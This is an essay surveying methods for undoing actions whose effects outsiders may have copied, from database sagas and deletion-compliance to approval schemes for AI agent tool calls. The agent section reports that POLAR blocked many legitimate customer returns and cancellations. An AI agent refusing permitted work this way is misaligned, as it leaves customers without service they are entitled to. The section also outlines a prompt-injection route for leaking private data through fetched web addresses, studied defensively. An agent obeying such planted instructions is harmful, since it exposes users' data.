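Korth and colleagues' theory can account for a crawler's copy because it models a read as storing a value in the reader's private variable. They call the database together with all such variables the augmented state. Their definition of commuting uses the augmented state, so it treats the crawler's copy as a change. But when they explain soundness in words, they compare only the database. A shop that also compared only the database could call its deletion sound even though a crawler had kept a copy, so the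 designer has to decide whether the reader's memory is part of the outcome.

Unsound compensation may still be acceptable. In another example from Korth and colleagues, a flight has 100 seats and 95 reservations. One customer reserves five seats, the system turns away a second customer who wants three, and the first customer then cancels. The flight ends with 95 reservations and a recorded rejection. Without the first customer, it would have had 98 reservations and no such rejection. The second customer may object to this outcome, but Korth and colleagues find it intuitively acceptable.

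For such cases they define a weaker test, in which the two outcomes only need to satisfy a relation that the designer chooses. The designer might require that certain conditions hold after the compensation if they would have held without the mistake. In the bicycle example, "the rival charges more than its cost of 400 euros" would still hold, but "the rival charges at least 800 euros" would not. Whether the shop has compensated adequately therefore depends on which condition the designer picks.

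The compensating program also needs information about what the dependents did. Korth and colleagues expect it to scan the database's log, starting from the first entry of the transaction it has to undo. If soundness matters, they advise showing uncommitted results only to transactions that meet the conditions of their theorems. But the shop's server log doesn't show what readers did with a page, and anyone can read a public page. Korth and colleagues also leave out actions such as dispensing cash, which no later entry in a database can reverse.

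### Holding output back

Cash machines are a central example in fault tolerance, the study of how systems recover from crashes. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, describes programs that exchange messages and regularly save their states. After a crash, a program restarts from a saved state, which may force other programs to go back too. If the sender returns to a moment before it sent a message, the receiver has to return to a moment before the message arrived. Otherwise the receiver would hold a message that nobody had sent, which is impossible in a correct run. In the worst case, one rollback forces another until every program is back at the start.

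If the shop restored Sunday's backup together with Sunday's logs, it would create this impossible situation, because the crawler would hold a page that the shop had no record of publishing. If the shop instead deletes the page but keeps its record of publishing it, the shop's records match the crawler's again, but the shop is no longer in Sunday's state.

Printers and cash machines can't roll back. Before releasing output to them, a system must make sure it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails afterwards. In their survey, Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem. The system can solve it by first saving its state or logging the events needed to recreate it. This delays the output, which they count as one of the drawbacks.

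This technique protects against crashes, and on its own it would only ensure that the shop could recover its wrong price. But the shop could also use the delay to have the agent check each new page before publishing it. Suppose that each hour a crawler copies a live page with probability 0.2, and then the agent checks the page and finds a mistake with probability 0.5. Without a delay, the probability that the crawler copies a wrong price before the agent finds it is $0.2/(1-0.8\times0.5)\approx0.33$. With a three-hour delay, the agent misses only one mistake in eight before publication, and the probability falls to about 0.04.

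The agent can benefit from the delay without knowing which crawlers exist, but only if it can find mistakes on an unpublished page. If it usually learns about wrong prices from customers' complaints, waiting three hours won't help.

### An e-mail server that rewinds what users have read

Ordinary rollback recovery doesn't let a system roll back past output it has released. Brown and Patterson's *Undo for Operators* (2003) describes an e-mail server they built that can do so and deals with the consequences afterwards.

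Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter badly and notices a day later. The operator rewinds the server by restoring everything on its disks from a snapshot, then repairs the filter. The system then replays the day's incoming mail and user requests on the repaired server. It can do this because a proxy between the users and the server recorded each request as an intention, such as "delete this message", with a permanent name for the message. If the proxy had recorded the resulting disk changes instead, the replay would have brought back the filter's mistakes.

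The replay may change a message that somebody has already read. The proxy therefore keeps fingerprints of what the server originally showed each user and compares them with the replay's output. If the user never saw the affected message, the system accepts the change silently, since it is probably a result of the repair. If a message the user saw has changed or disappeared, the system puts an apology and explanation in the user's mailbox. Users may also have acted on what they read, for example by deleting a message. If the replay changes the contents of a deleted message, the system can cancel the deletion, inform the user and let them decide again.

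Senders outside the system need different treatment. When the server rejects a message, it immediately tells the sender that delivery has failed but that it will keep trying, typically for four hours. If the operator repairs a faulty setting in that time, the message can still go through. Once the server has sent the final rejection, the system does not deliver the message in a replay, because the sender may already have reacted.

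Brown and Patterson tested the system with simulated peak traffic for 10,000 users. It added 62 milliseconds to an empty delivery session and 484 milliseconds to the median mail-reading session. They estimated that the log would grow by 0.45 gigabytes a day per 1,000 users, so a 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of activity for all 10,000. Rewinding took nearly ten minutes. A faster method took eight seconds, but the operator could not cancel the rewind. The replay processed 8.8 requests per second, compared with 6.7 in the original traffic, so half an hour of peak traffic would take about 23 minutes to replay.

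This overhead seems reasonable for recovering lost mail, but the test involved no human users. Brown and Patterson expected, but had not yet tested, that people would accept altered messages if the system explained the changes, because people already accepted notices from virus filters.

The shop could put a similar proxy in front of its website and record which version of a page each visitor received. But it could not reach a crawler the way the e-mail server reaches its readers, who all have mailboxes on that server. The proxy would also have no record of people who got the price from the crawler's copy. Brown and Patterson chose not to address unsending e-mail that had gone out to the internet.

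### Undoing in causal order

A program that runs alone can undo its steps one by one, starting with the last. When several programs run at once, there may be several last steps, as *Bridging Causal Reversibility and Time Reversibility* (2022) points out. For this case, Vincent Danos and Jean Krivine developed a rule in 2004 that theorists call causal-consistent reversibility. The system may undo an action only after undoing everything that depends on it. It can undo independent actions in any order.

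Danos and Krivine built the rule into RCCS, a reversible version of CCS, which is a formal language for describing programs that communicate. Each process has the form $m\triangleright p$, where $p$ is the program still to run and $m$ is a memory of past actions. In *A verification algorithm for Declarative Concurrent Programming*, a process that takes a reversible action $a$ adds an entry $\langle\theta,a,q\rangle$ to $m$, where $\theta$ is an identifier and $q$ is any alternative that the process gave up by choosing $a$. Two processes that communicate store the same identifier, so they have to undo the communication together.

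Suppose the shop publishes the bicycle page, a crawler copies it, and a price-comparison site repeats the price from the crawler's database. Meanwhile, the shop updates its stock of helmets. The comparison site has to undo its step first, then the crawler and the shop have to undo the copying jointly, and then the shop can undo the publication. The shop can undo the helmet update at any point, because nothing else depends on it.

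This order prevents the same impossible situation that rollback protocols avoid. According to *Reversibility in Massive Concurrent Systems* (2011), undoing this way leads only to states that the system could have reached earlier by taking independent actions in a different order. If the shop removed the publication from the history and left the crawler's step in place, the crawler would have copied a page that nobody had published. Deleting the page is a further action rather than a backward step in this sense, because it leaves both the publication and the copying in the history.

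A designer can also mark actions as irreversible. RCCS then stores only an identifier in the memory and offers no backward action. If the designer marks the crawler's copying as irreversible, the shop can never undo the publication, because it would have to undo the copying first. In planning theory, whether an action is reversible depends on the action and the states in which the agent might take it. Here it also depends on what others do later. The shop could still have undone the publication at half past nine on Monday, but not from ten o'clock.

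None of this needs a central record, since each process records its own steps, but every process has to follow the rule. *On Asynchrony and Reversibility in CCS* (2026) lists debugging among the uses of causal-consistent reversibility, and a programmer debugging a system can usually control all its parts. A crawler's operator has no obligation to reverse a step when the shop does. The same paper notes that researchers have studied reversibility less when communication is asynchronous, as on the web, where a page waits on a server until somebody fetches it.

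### Deletion as if the data had never arrived

Some privacy researchers require that a deletion leave everything as if the data had never existed. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) turns this into a precise standard called deletion-compliance. The standard involves three parties: a data collector $X$, a person $Y$ who sends data to $X$ and later asks it to delete all of it, and an environment $Z$, which stands for everyone else.

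The standard compares two runs. In the real run, $Y$ sends the data and has it deleted. In the ideal run, $Y$ stays silent throughout. At the end of each run, $\text{state}_X$ is what the collector still stores and $\text{view}_Z$ includes every message that the others have received. A test $D$ looks at both and answers 1 or 0, in an attempt to tell which run took place. The collector is compliant if

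$$\left|\Pr\left[D(\text{state}_X^{\text{real}},\text{view}_Z^{\text{real}})=1\right]-\Pr\left[D(\text{state}_X^{\text{ideal}},\text{view}_Z^{\text{ideal}})=1\right]\right|\le\varepsilon(\lambda)$$

for every test $D$ and for every $Y$ and $Z$ with realistic computing power. Here $\lambda$ is a security setting, such as the length of a password, and $\varepsilon(\lambda)$ must shrink extremely fast as $\lambda$ grows. The comparison resembles the one that Armstrong and Levinstein make with a world in which nobody switched the agent on, except that here the world lacks one person's data.

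Suppose the shop deletes the customer's review, which contains her home address, after three hours at her request. Let $D$ output 1 if the address appears in the messages that others received. If a crawler copies a live page with probability 0.2 per hour, $D$ outputs 1 with probability 0.488 in the real run and 0 in the ideal run. The standard must also hold in an environment where somebody opens the page immediately, and there the two probabilities differ by 1. The shop therefore fails the standard because it publishes reviews, even if nobody ever opened this one.

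This helps when copies are hidden, because an auditor can reach the verdict without finding any. However, every collector that publishes what people send it also fails the standard, so a review that thousands of people saved gets the same verdict as one that nobody read.

The standard is just as strict about what the collector stores. A gap in memory that shows a file used to be there counts as a trace. So does the empty internal table that a database kept after Waghmare and Sufi dropped the table they had created. Garg and colleagues recommend history-independent data structures, whose layout in memory doesn't reveal earlier operations. They also mention a weaker variant in which the collector may keep a record that it deleted something, but not of what it deleted.

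The strict standard conflicts with methods that rely on records. The shop has to record where the customer's data went to delete it properly, but the strict standard then requires it to delete that record too. If another copy turns up a month later, the shop will no longer know whom it gave the address to. The weaker variant might not help much, since a list of recipients could itself reveal something about the data.

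Collectors often have good reasons to pass data on, so Garg and colleagues define a conditional version of compliance, which assumes that the recipients handle deletion properly. Their example is a small company that rents storage from a larger one and forwards its users' deletion requests. The test then compares what the collector and the others still store, not every message the others once received. An archive that carried out every removal request would meet the condition. If an archive ignored the requests, the shop could still be conditionally compliant, because the fault would lie with the archive, but the customer's address would remain available.

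Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that the original standard mixes deletion with a separate, strong privacy requirement: no outsider can tell whether the deleted data was ever there. They define deletion without that requirement, and history-independent data structures satisfy their definition. This would let more collectors show that they handle deletion properly, but the customer would need a separate privacy guarantee to protect her from copies held by others.

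All these definitions assume an honest collector. Garg and colleagues point out that users can't generally verify a deletion, because a dishonest collector could always keep a secret copy.

### The duty to inform other holders

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased under certain conditions. Two of its provisions require a company to inform others, but the regulation doesn't require the company to undo every disclosure it has made.

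If the company has made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take "reasonable steps, including technical measures" to inform other controllers that the person wants them to erase links and copies. A controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. Article 19 requires the company to tell each recipient to whom it has disclosed the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the company must also tell her who the recipients are.

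For the customer's address, the shop would probably have to contact the search engines and archives that it knows hold the page. It would not have to look for copies it doesn't know about. The regulation generally doesn't apply to someone who saved the page for purely personal use, and it doesn't cover a wrong bicycle price, which isn't personal data. Copies may remain even if the shop fulfills its duty, because it has to inform the other holders but can't force them to act.

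Deletion-compliance also goes further than the GDPR by requiring the collector to remove stored information that depends on the deleted data. On Garg and colleagues' reading, the regulation requires only the deletion of the data itself. Their example is machine-learning models, some of which memorize parts of their training data. A company could delete the customer's review and keep a model that can still reproduce her address.

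### If the holder is unknown

The methods differ in what they need from the people or systems that have seen the effect:

| Method | What counts as success | What it needs | If the holder is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saga | The system has compensated for every completed step | Compensations that eventually succeed | Can succeed while ignoring the copy |
| Sound compensation | The result is the same as if only the dependents had run | A record of the dependents and what they did | Nobody can check the result |
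| Output commit | The system releases only output from a state it can recover | Control over output | Works before release, but offers no remedy afterwards |
| Undoable e-mail server | Users get an explanation if something they saw has changed | A record of what each user saw, and a way to reach them | The explanation has no recipient |
| Causal-consistent reversibility | The system undoes all dependents first | Cooperation from every process involved | The shop can't undo its own step |
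| Deletion-compliance | Nobody can tell that the data ever arrived | Control over output and careful storage | The collector fails as soon as it publishes |
| Conditional deletion-compliance | Nobody still stores a trace of the data | Cooperation from the recipients | The copy may remain without the collector being at fault |
| GDPR Articles 17(2) and 19 | The company has informed other holders | Reasonable efforts to identify and contact them | The company may have met its duty while the copy remains |

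The shop can obtain only a partial record of dependents. It could write to the operator of any crawler named in its server log. But if that operator sells its database, the buyers appear only in the operator's records. To trace each further step, the shop needs another organisation to keep records and share them.

The shop usually needs to know who holds a copy before it can ask for cooperation, but it can sometimes ask without knowing. It could leave a correction at the old web address instead of a "not found" reply. Any holder that checked the page again would learn that the price was wrong, even if the shop did not know about that holder. For the customer's review, the shop could leave a notice that asks people to delete their copies, without repeating her address. The notice would not reach holders that never check back, and it could alert a hostile reader that the missing page was worth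 looking for.

The shop can control output regardless of who would hold a copy, but it has to do so before publication. It could show a new page only to its own staff for three hours, or automatically remove home addresses from reviews before they appear. Once the page is public, the shop can only prevent further copies, just as the cash machine can't take back money the customer has already taken.

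## How do current AI agent systems rate whether a tool call can be undone?

An agent based on a language model acts through tool calls. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, such as "publish page" and the page's text, and an ordinary program carries out the command. That program can also hold the command until somebody approves it, so whoever runs the agent can control its output without knowing who would copy a page. Several systems from 2026 use this checkpoint to sort calls by whether anyone could undo them. Others let the agent act and prepare a way to undo the action.

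### Preparing the way back

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of language-model agents. For each operation, the system stores the inputs, the outputs, the agent's reasons and a "semantic inverse operation" that should cancel the effect. It also keeps a graph of how operations depend on each other. If a flight booking fails, the system uses the graph to find the related hotel and train bookings and cancels them, starting with the latest.

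Chang and Geng write that a workflow ends either in a new committed state or in a "coherently compensated return to the original state". Their travel example doesn't support this claim, which is stronger than the one Garcia-Molina and Salem made for sagas. After the agent cancels the room, the hotel may still hold the guest's name and dates. The graph lists only the agents' own operations, so it includes neither the hotel's record nor a step to remove it.

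*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system called STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services. It treats each repair as a transaction, and an "undo agent" keeps a stack of the steps taken. A severity score determines whether the system keeps the repair or the undo agent reverses it. Such a score can register damage that comparing settings would miss, as in Slack's outage, where errors rose after the old settings were restored. But Slack had already reversed its own steps when the outage got worse, so a stack of those steps would not have helped.

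Rollback mechanisms are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between sessions and found a rollback mechanism in 27. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The count is rough, because two people who separately coded a sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as including rollback. Too little searching is unlikely to have lowered the count, though, because most search rounds deliberately looked for work on rollback, deletion and similar topics.

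Of the 27 works, some revert the agent's own memory, some compensate for a half-finished workflow, and some undo an effect on the outside world. Only the last kind could do anything about a copy the agent cannot observe, and Ding and colleagues believe it is the rarest.

Restoring an agent can cause new outside effects. Ding and colleagues cite research on this problem, called ACR-Fence. An agent that returns to a checkpoint may word its next request slightly differently, so the outside service treats it as new and might take a second payment. If the shop restored its agent to Monday morning, the agent might email the wrong price to subscribers again.

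### Five classes for tool calls

Waghmare and Sufi rate calls before the agent makes them. Their scheme, Reversibility Classes, has five levels. The shop examples are added here.

| Class | What it means | Suggested policy | Shop example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Read the stock list |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration is possible | Act, then notify | Edit a private draft after saving the old version |
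| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable substitute at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Order a part that the shop can return for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Change who can log in |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, or destruction that nobody can repair | Never act without approval | Publish the bicycle page |

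R1 requires all three of their conditions for exact restoration. The third is that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. R2 resembles the reversal budgets of Canonaco and colleagues, except that a person declares the limit instead of a planner calculating it.

A class describes what happens if an agent with particular permissions makes the call and it succeeds as requested. If a call has several effects, the worst one sets the class. Rules can lower the class for a narrow form of a call, such as a file edit that only shows a preview. Unrecognised calls count as R4. By default, the program that enforces the classes asks a person about R2, R3 and R4, and leaves R0 and R1 to the agent's existing permissions.

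A deployment can also move a call down to R1 by saving the earlier state first. It must declare what it saves, how to restore it and how long it keeps the saved version. If the save fails, the original class applies again. No such exception can lower the class of a disclosure, so the shop's agent would still have had to ask before publishing the page, even with Sunday's backup.

This works well for the bicycle page because whoever writes the label only has to know that anyone can read a public page. Nobody has to find the crawler or estimate how often it visits.

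### If outsiders only happen to see the change

By convention, whether the scheme counts hidden copies depends on the call's purpose. It rates a call R4 if the call is meant to deliver content to outsiders, even if somebody could later delete the stored message. If a call changes something and only notifies outsiders as a side effect, the scheme ignores the notification and rates only whether the agent can reverse the change.

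Suppose the shop's agent enters the bicycle's price in a product database instead of publishing a page, and the website displays whatever the database contains. The old price is on record, and the agent is allowed to restore it. Someone labeling the tool could reasonably treat the display as incidental and choose R1, so the agent would change the price without asking. But the crawler would still copy the same wrong price as before.

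This convention conflicts with the third condition, which makes no exception for outsiders who see a change by accident. But most tools on a shared system notify somebody or leave a log entry that others can read. If each of those counted as disclosure, nearly every change would be R4 and the classes would be of little use. A reachability penalty has the same problem when the state includes a permanent log of every action. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every possible notification may assign higher classes, and that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

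Disclosure can also happen through calls that look harmless. When an agent fetches a web page, it sends the address to an outside server, and an attacker can trick the agent into putting private data in that address. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore includes a session guard. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises the rating to R4 for every call that could send data out, unless all of the call's destinations are on an approved list.

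The guard was tested on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from 2025. Some runs contained instructions planted by an attacker. In 29 runs, the attack succeeded and the action responsible could be identified. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while a simple rule that asked before every write would have caught 18. The guard would have caught the other 11 because it treats web visits as possible leaks. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times.

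The guard would have caught more attacks with almost no extra approvals, but it wouldn't have reduced the number of approvals. The runs were recordings, which can't show whether people would have approved the right calls or what the agent would have done after a refusal. Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that the system reduces harm in practice.

### How often the reviewer changed a label

The scheme's registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It places 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Waghmare and Sufi wrote and checked these labels with the help of AI and still call them drafts.

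Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving out two for lack of evidence. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. The check was not independent, because Sufi is one of the authors and approved, in batches, ratings that an AI had proposed for 139 of the tools. Among these, the AI rated a browser search tool as having no effect because it had overlooked an option that writes the results to a file.

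The overall match of 51% makes the registry look worse than it probably is, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise the match to about 74%. The reviewer kept 28 of the 34 R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels.

The middle classes did much worse, especially R1, which lets an agent change something without asking:

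| Registry label | Same class | Higher class | Lower class | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 28 | 6 | – | 0 |
| R1 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | 5 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| R3 | 11 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| R4 | 30 | – | 4 | 0 |

The review confirmed only one of the 31 tools that the registry calls restorable (R1). It moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the disagreements partly to different assumptions about who might observe a change and who must carry out the recovery. An agent that relied on the R1 labels would act without asking in the cases where it matters most how a rating accounts for outside observers.

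A tool's developers can also describe its effects. MCP has optional hints for whether a tool only reads, whether it destroys anything, and whether it deals with the outside world. Under the standard, software should not trust these hints unless it trusts their source. Waghmare and Sufi used the hints to assign classes to 481 tools. They classed read-only tools as R0 and tools that could change the outside world as R4. The rest were R3 if they were destructive and R1 if not, so no combination of hints gives R2.

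The hints and the registry disagreed on 118 tools. For 20 of these, including 14 that the registry labels irreversible, the hints would have let the agent act without asking although the registry required approval. For 41 others, only the hints would have required approval. These figures show how much approval requirements depend on the source of the labels, but they don't show which source is better, since the registry may be wrong.

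### Running the undo commands

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the undo operations behind the labels, including the one that left a database table behind and the snapshot that erased a second writer's work. Another test covered Git commits, which the registry labels R1 because a soft reset can remove the last commit from the branch without changing the files. After an ordinary commit, the reset restored everything they measured. But if the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset did not restore the markers Git uses to record that a merge is in progress. The files looked right, but Git would have treated the next commit as an ordinary commit instead of a merge.

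If another contributor had made a commit after the agent's, the same undo command removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, because the command removes whichever commit is latest. The contributor's file remained on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented the wrong commit from being removed, but the agent's commit then stayed in place until somebody intervened.

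The database tests show why a match with the earlier state is not enough. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the agent dropped the table. This returned the database to exactly the state it was in before the agent acted, but it also deleted the new row. Under the planning definition, this is a perfect reversal if the earlier state is the target, and a measure that compared the result only with that state would not penalize it.

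Some labels were too strict. The registry labels a database update R4 because the change becomes permanent before the tool reports back. But the researchers could restore the old value if they had saved it first and nobody had changed the row since the update. If somebody had, their procedure kept the newer value.

The same tool can need different labels in different settings. The researchers typed text into forms in three browsers, closed the tabs, and reopened them. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons, was lost in all three. The registry rates closing a tab R3 regardless of what the tab contains.

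None of these tests checked for copies held by outsiders. The files, databases and browsers were all local, and no real user could see them. The Git comparison also left out dangling objects, so it would have counted a soft reset as a full restoration even if the abandoned commit contained a password. The results are good evidence about undo commands on a single machine, but not about the third condition for exact restoration.

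### Scoring the path back

Kang and colleagues' own system, POLAR, looks for a way to undo a call before it allows the call. A person, the curator, first writes down how each tool's effects relate to other tools. The relations fall into five tiers, and each tier gives a score between 0 and 1:

| Tier | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly reverses this one | $w$ |
| T2 | The tool can reverse its own effect while some condition holds | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
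| T3 | Another tool compensates for it, with a loss | $w(1-w_{\text{loss}})$ |
| T4 | The tool uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | The tool affects an outside party | 0 |

Here $w$ is the curator's confidence in the relation and $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the size of the loss, such as a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.95, a T3 step scores 0.855 if the loss is 0.1 and 0.76 if the loss is 0.2.

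POLAR works backward through the proposed calls and looks for an undo step for each. The score of the whole plan $\pi$ is that of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u)$$

POLAR blocks the call and sends a fixed refusal if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete plan. The score is the minimum across the plan's steps, so many safe steps can't hide an irreversible one. For example, a booking change that scores 0.855 would pass on its own, but adding an email to the customer would bring the score down to 0. Using the minimum also gives ten steps that score 0.81 each the same rating as one, though ten cancellation fees cost more than one.

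The zero for outside effects should cover the bicycle page, but the instructions for curators could lead to a different result. Curators work through a list of questions, and the first one that fits determines the tier. The first is whether another tool exactly reverses this one on some recorded fact, and the question about outside parties comes fifth. "Delete page" does reverse "publish page" on the fact "the page is up". A curator who followed the list literally would put publishing in T1 with a score of up to 1, so POLAR would allow it. Kang and colleagues warn that POLAR may wrongly approve a call if the curator lists a way to undo it but omits an irreversible effect.

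The evaluation of POLAR used simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, with six language models as agents and 150 runs for each of the 18 combinations of model and business. Mean task reward was higher with POLAR than with no safety check in 8 of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

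Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm. An agent can complete its task and still disclose a customer's address to a stranger. POLAR can also lower the reward by blocking something the customer wanted. Of the 1,745 calls it blocked, 48% would have had an outside effect. In retail, these were mainly returns, exchanges and cancellations, which are often legitimate requests. Nobody labeled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the share of justified refusals is unknown.

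It is also unclear whether the search for an undo plan helped. In another test on the airline tasks, the researchers switched off every tier except T1. The airline's tools have no T1 relations, so POLAR refused almost every change, yet the reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with all the tiers on. The weaker models may have made so many wrong changes that refusing most of them helped. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown POLAR to be better than a crude blocker, and they never carried out the undo plans to see if they worked.

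### Three ratings for one email

*Revisable by Design* rates actions to help an agent decide how much of its work to keep when a user changes their mind partway through. It classifies every action as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. The paper uses "idempotent" for actions that change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file. The word normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, so it would also cover deleting a page, which does change something.

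When the user revises the request, the agent looks for its earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the revision and goes back to just before it, reversing or compensating for later actions where it can. The researchers tested this on tasks such as planning an event, mostly with the language model DeepSeek-V3. Going back selectively produced results of about the same quality as starting over (3.07 against 3.17 on a scale from 1 to 5) and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run instead of 11.41. The tools were simulated and the researchers assigned each one its class, so the labels were correct by construction.

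The three schemes disagree on some very ordinary actions. Some entries below apply a scheme's definitions to a case that its authors don't discuss.

| Action | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues | *Revisable by Design* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a web page | R0, or R4 if the session guard applies | No check, since the tool only reads | Idempotent |
| Send an email | R4 | 0 | Compensable by sending a correction |
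| Book a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee | R2 | Between 0 and 1, depending on the fee | Compensable |
| Publish the bicycle page | R4 | 0, or up to 1 if the curator lists deletion as its reverse | Reversible if deletion counts as its reverse |
| Delete the only copy of a file | R4 | Blocked, as there is no way back | Irreversible |

The email gets different ratings because the schemes define success differently. A correction is usually good enough for a user who wants to move a dinner, and *Revisable by Design* requires only that the result be acceptable under the revised request. A correction would achieve nothing if the email had contained a customer's address. None of the schemes can distinguish these emails by tool name, though Waghmare and Sufi's rules could if the difference appeared in the call's arguments.

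The search for conflicts in *Revisable by Design* skips actions labeled reversible, so it can miss a conflict when a label is wrong. Suppose the owner decides that the bicycle shouldn't be announced yet, and the agent's only relevant action was publishing the page. If that action is labeled "reversible", the search finds no conflict. The agent may still delete the page when it makes a new plan, but it gets no warning that deletion might not be enough.

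The paper also proves that conflicting compensable actions carry a penalty no algorithm can avoid, and that conflicting irreversible actions make it impossible to satisfy the revised request fully. The proof follows from the class definitions, so it is only as reliable as the labels. The paper summarizes a task by its reversibility ratio, the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. For a shop agent with tools to read, publish, delete and send email, the ratio is 0.75 if publishing and deleting both count as reversible, and 0.5 if publishing doesn't. The ratio ignores how often the agent uses each tool, so adding ten reading tools would raise it without making any page easier to recall.

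### Labels compared with the formal measures

A label gives publishing the same rating whether or not a crawler copies the page, as does a measure based only on the agent's history. An R4 label is correct if the page is copied and too strict otherwise. But a person who knows that crawlers exist assigns the label, so it gives the agent information it could never get from its own deletions.

A reachability penalty can include the same knowledge if a designer adds the crawler to the model. This takes more work than labeling a tool, since the designer has to specify when copies appear and what they prevent, but the penalty can then be calculated for actions and sequences the designer never considered. It can also depend on how long a page stays up, which a label takes into account only if somebody has written a rule for it.

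The two approaches also respond differently to omissions. Relative reachability gives no warning if a designer forgets to include the crawler. If a tool is missing from the registry, Waghmare and Sufi's system treats it as R4 and asks for approval. That default seems clearly safer, but it protects only against missing labels. The system doesn't recheck the labels tools already have, and the review suggests that wrong labels may be common in R1.

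The top class, R4, is also very broad. Publishing a corrected comma, a wrong price or a customer's home address is always R4, whether one person or a million read the page. Relative reachability at least gives a second copy some extra weight, and the reward of Klassen and colleagues gives less weight to a copy in an unread archive than to one that a dangerous reader finds. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes should complement a severity assessment, not replace it. Without a severity assessment, an owner who publishes fifty pages a day would get fifty identical approval requests, and might stop reading them before reaching the one for the page with the address.

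Waiting for approval can allow more copies to be made if the risky action has already happened. When the shop's agent notices the wrong price, it should delete the page quickly. But Waghmare and Sufi put changes to availability in R3, and taking down a live page could count as one, in which case the agent would have to wait for the owner's approval. If a crawler has a 0.2 probability of copying the live page each hour, a two-hour wait adds a 36% chance of a copy that prompt deletion would have prevented. The rule against lowering a class covers only disclosures, so the shop can record an exception for taking pages down, but someone has to anticipate the need before the mistake happens.
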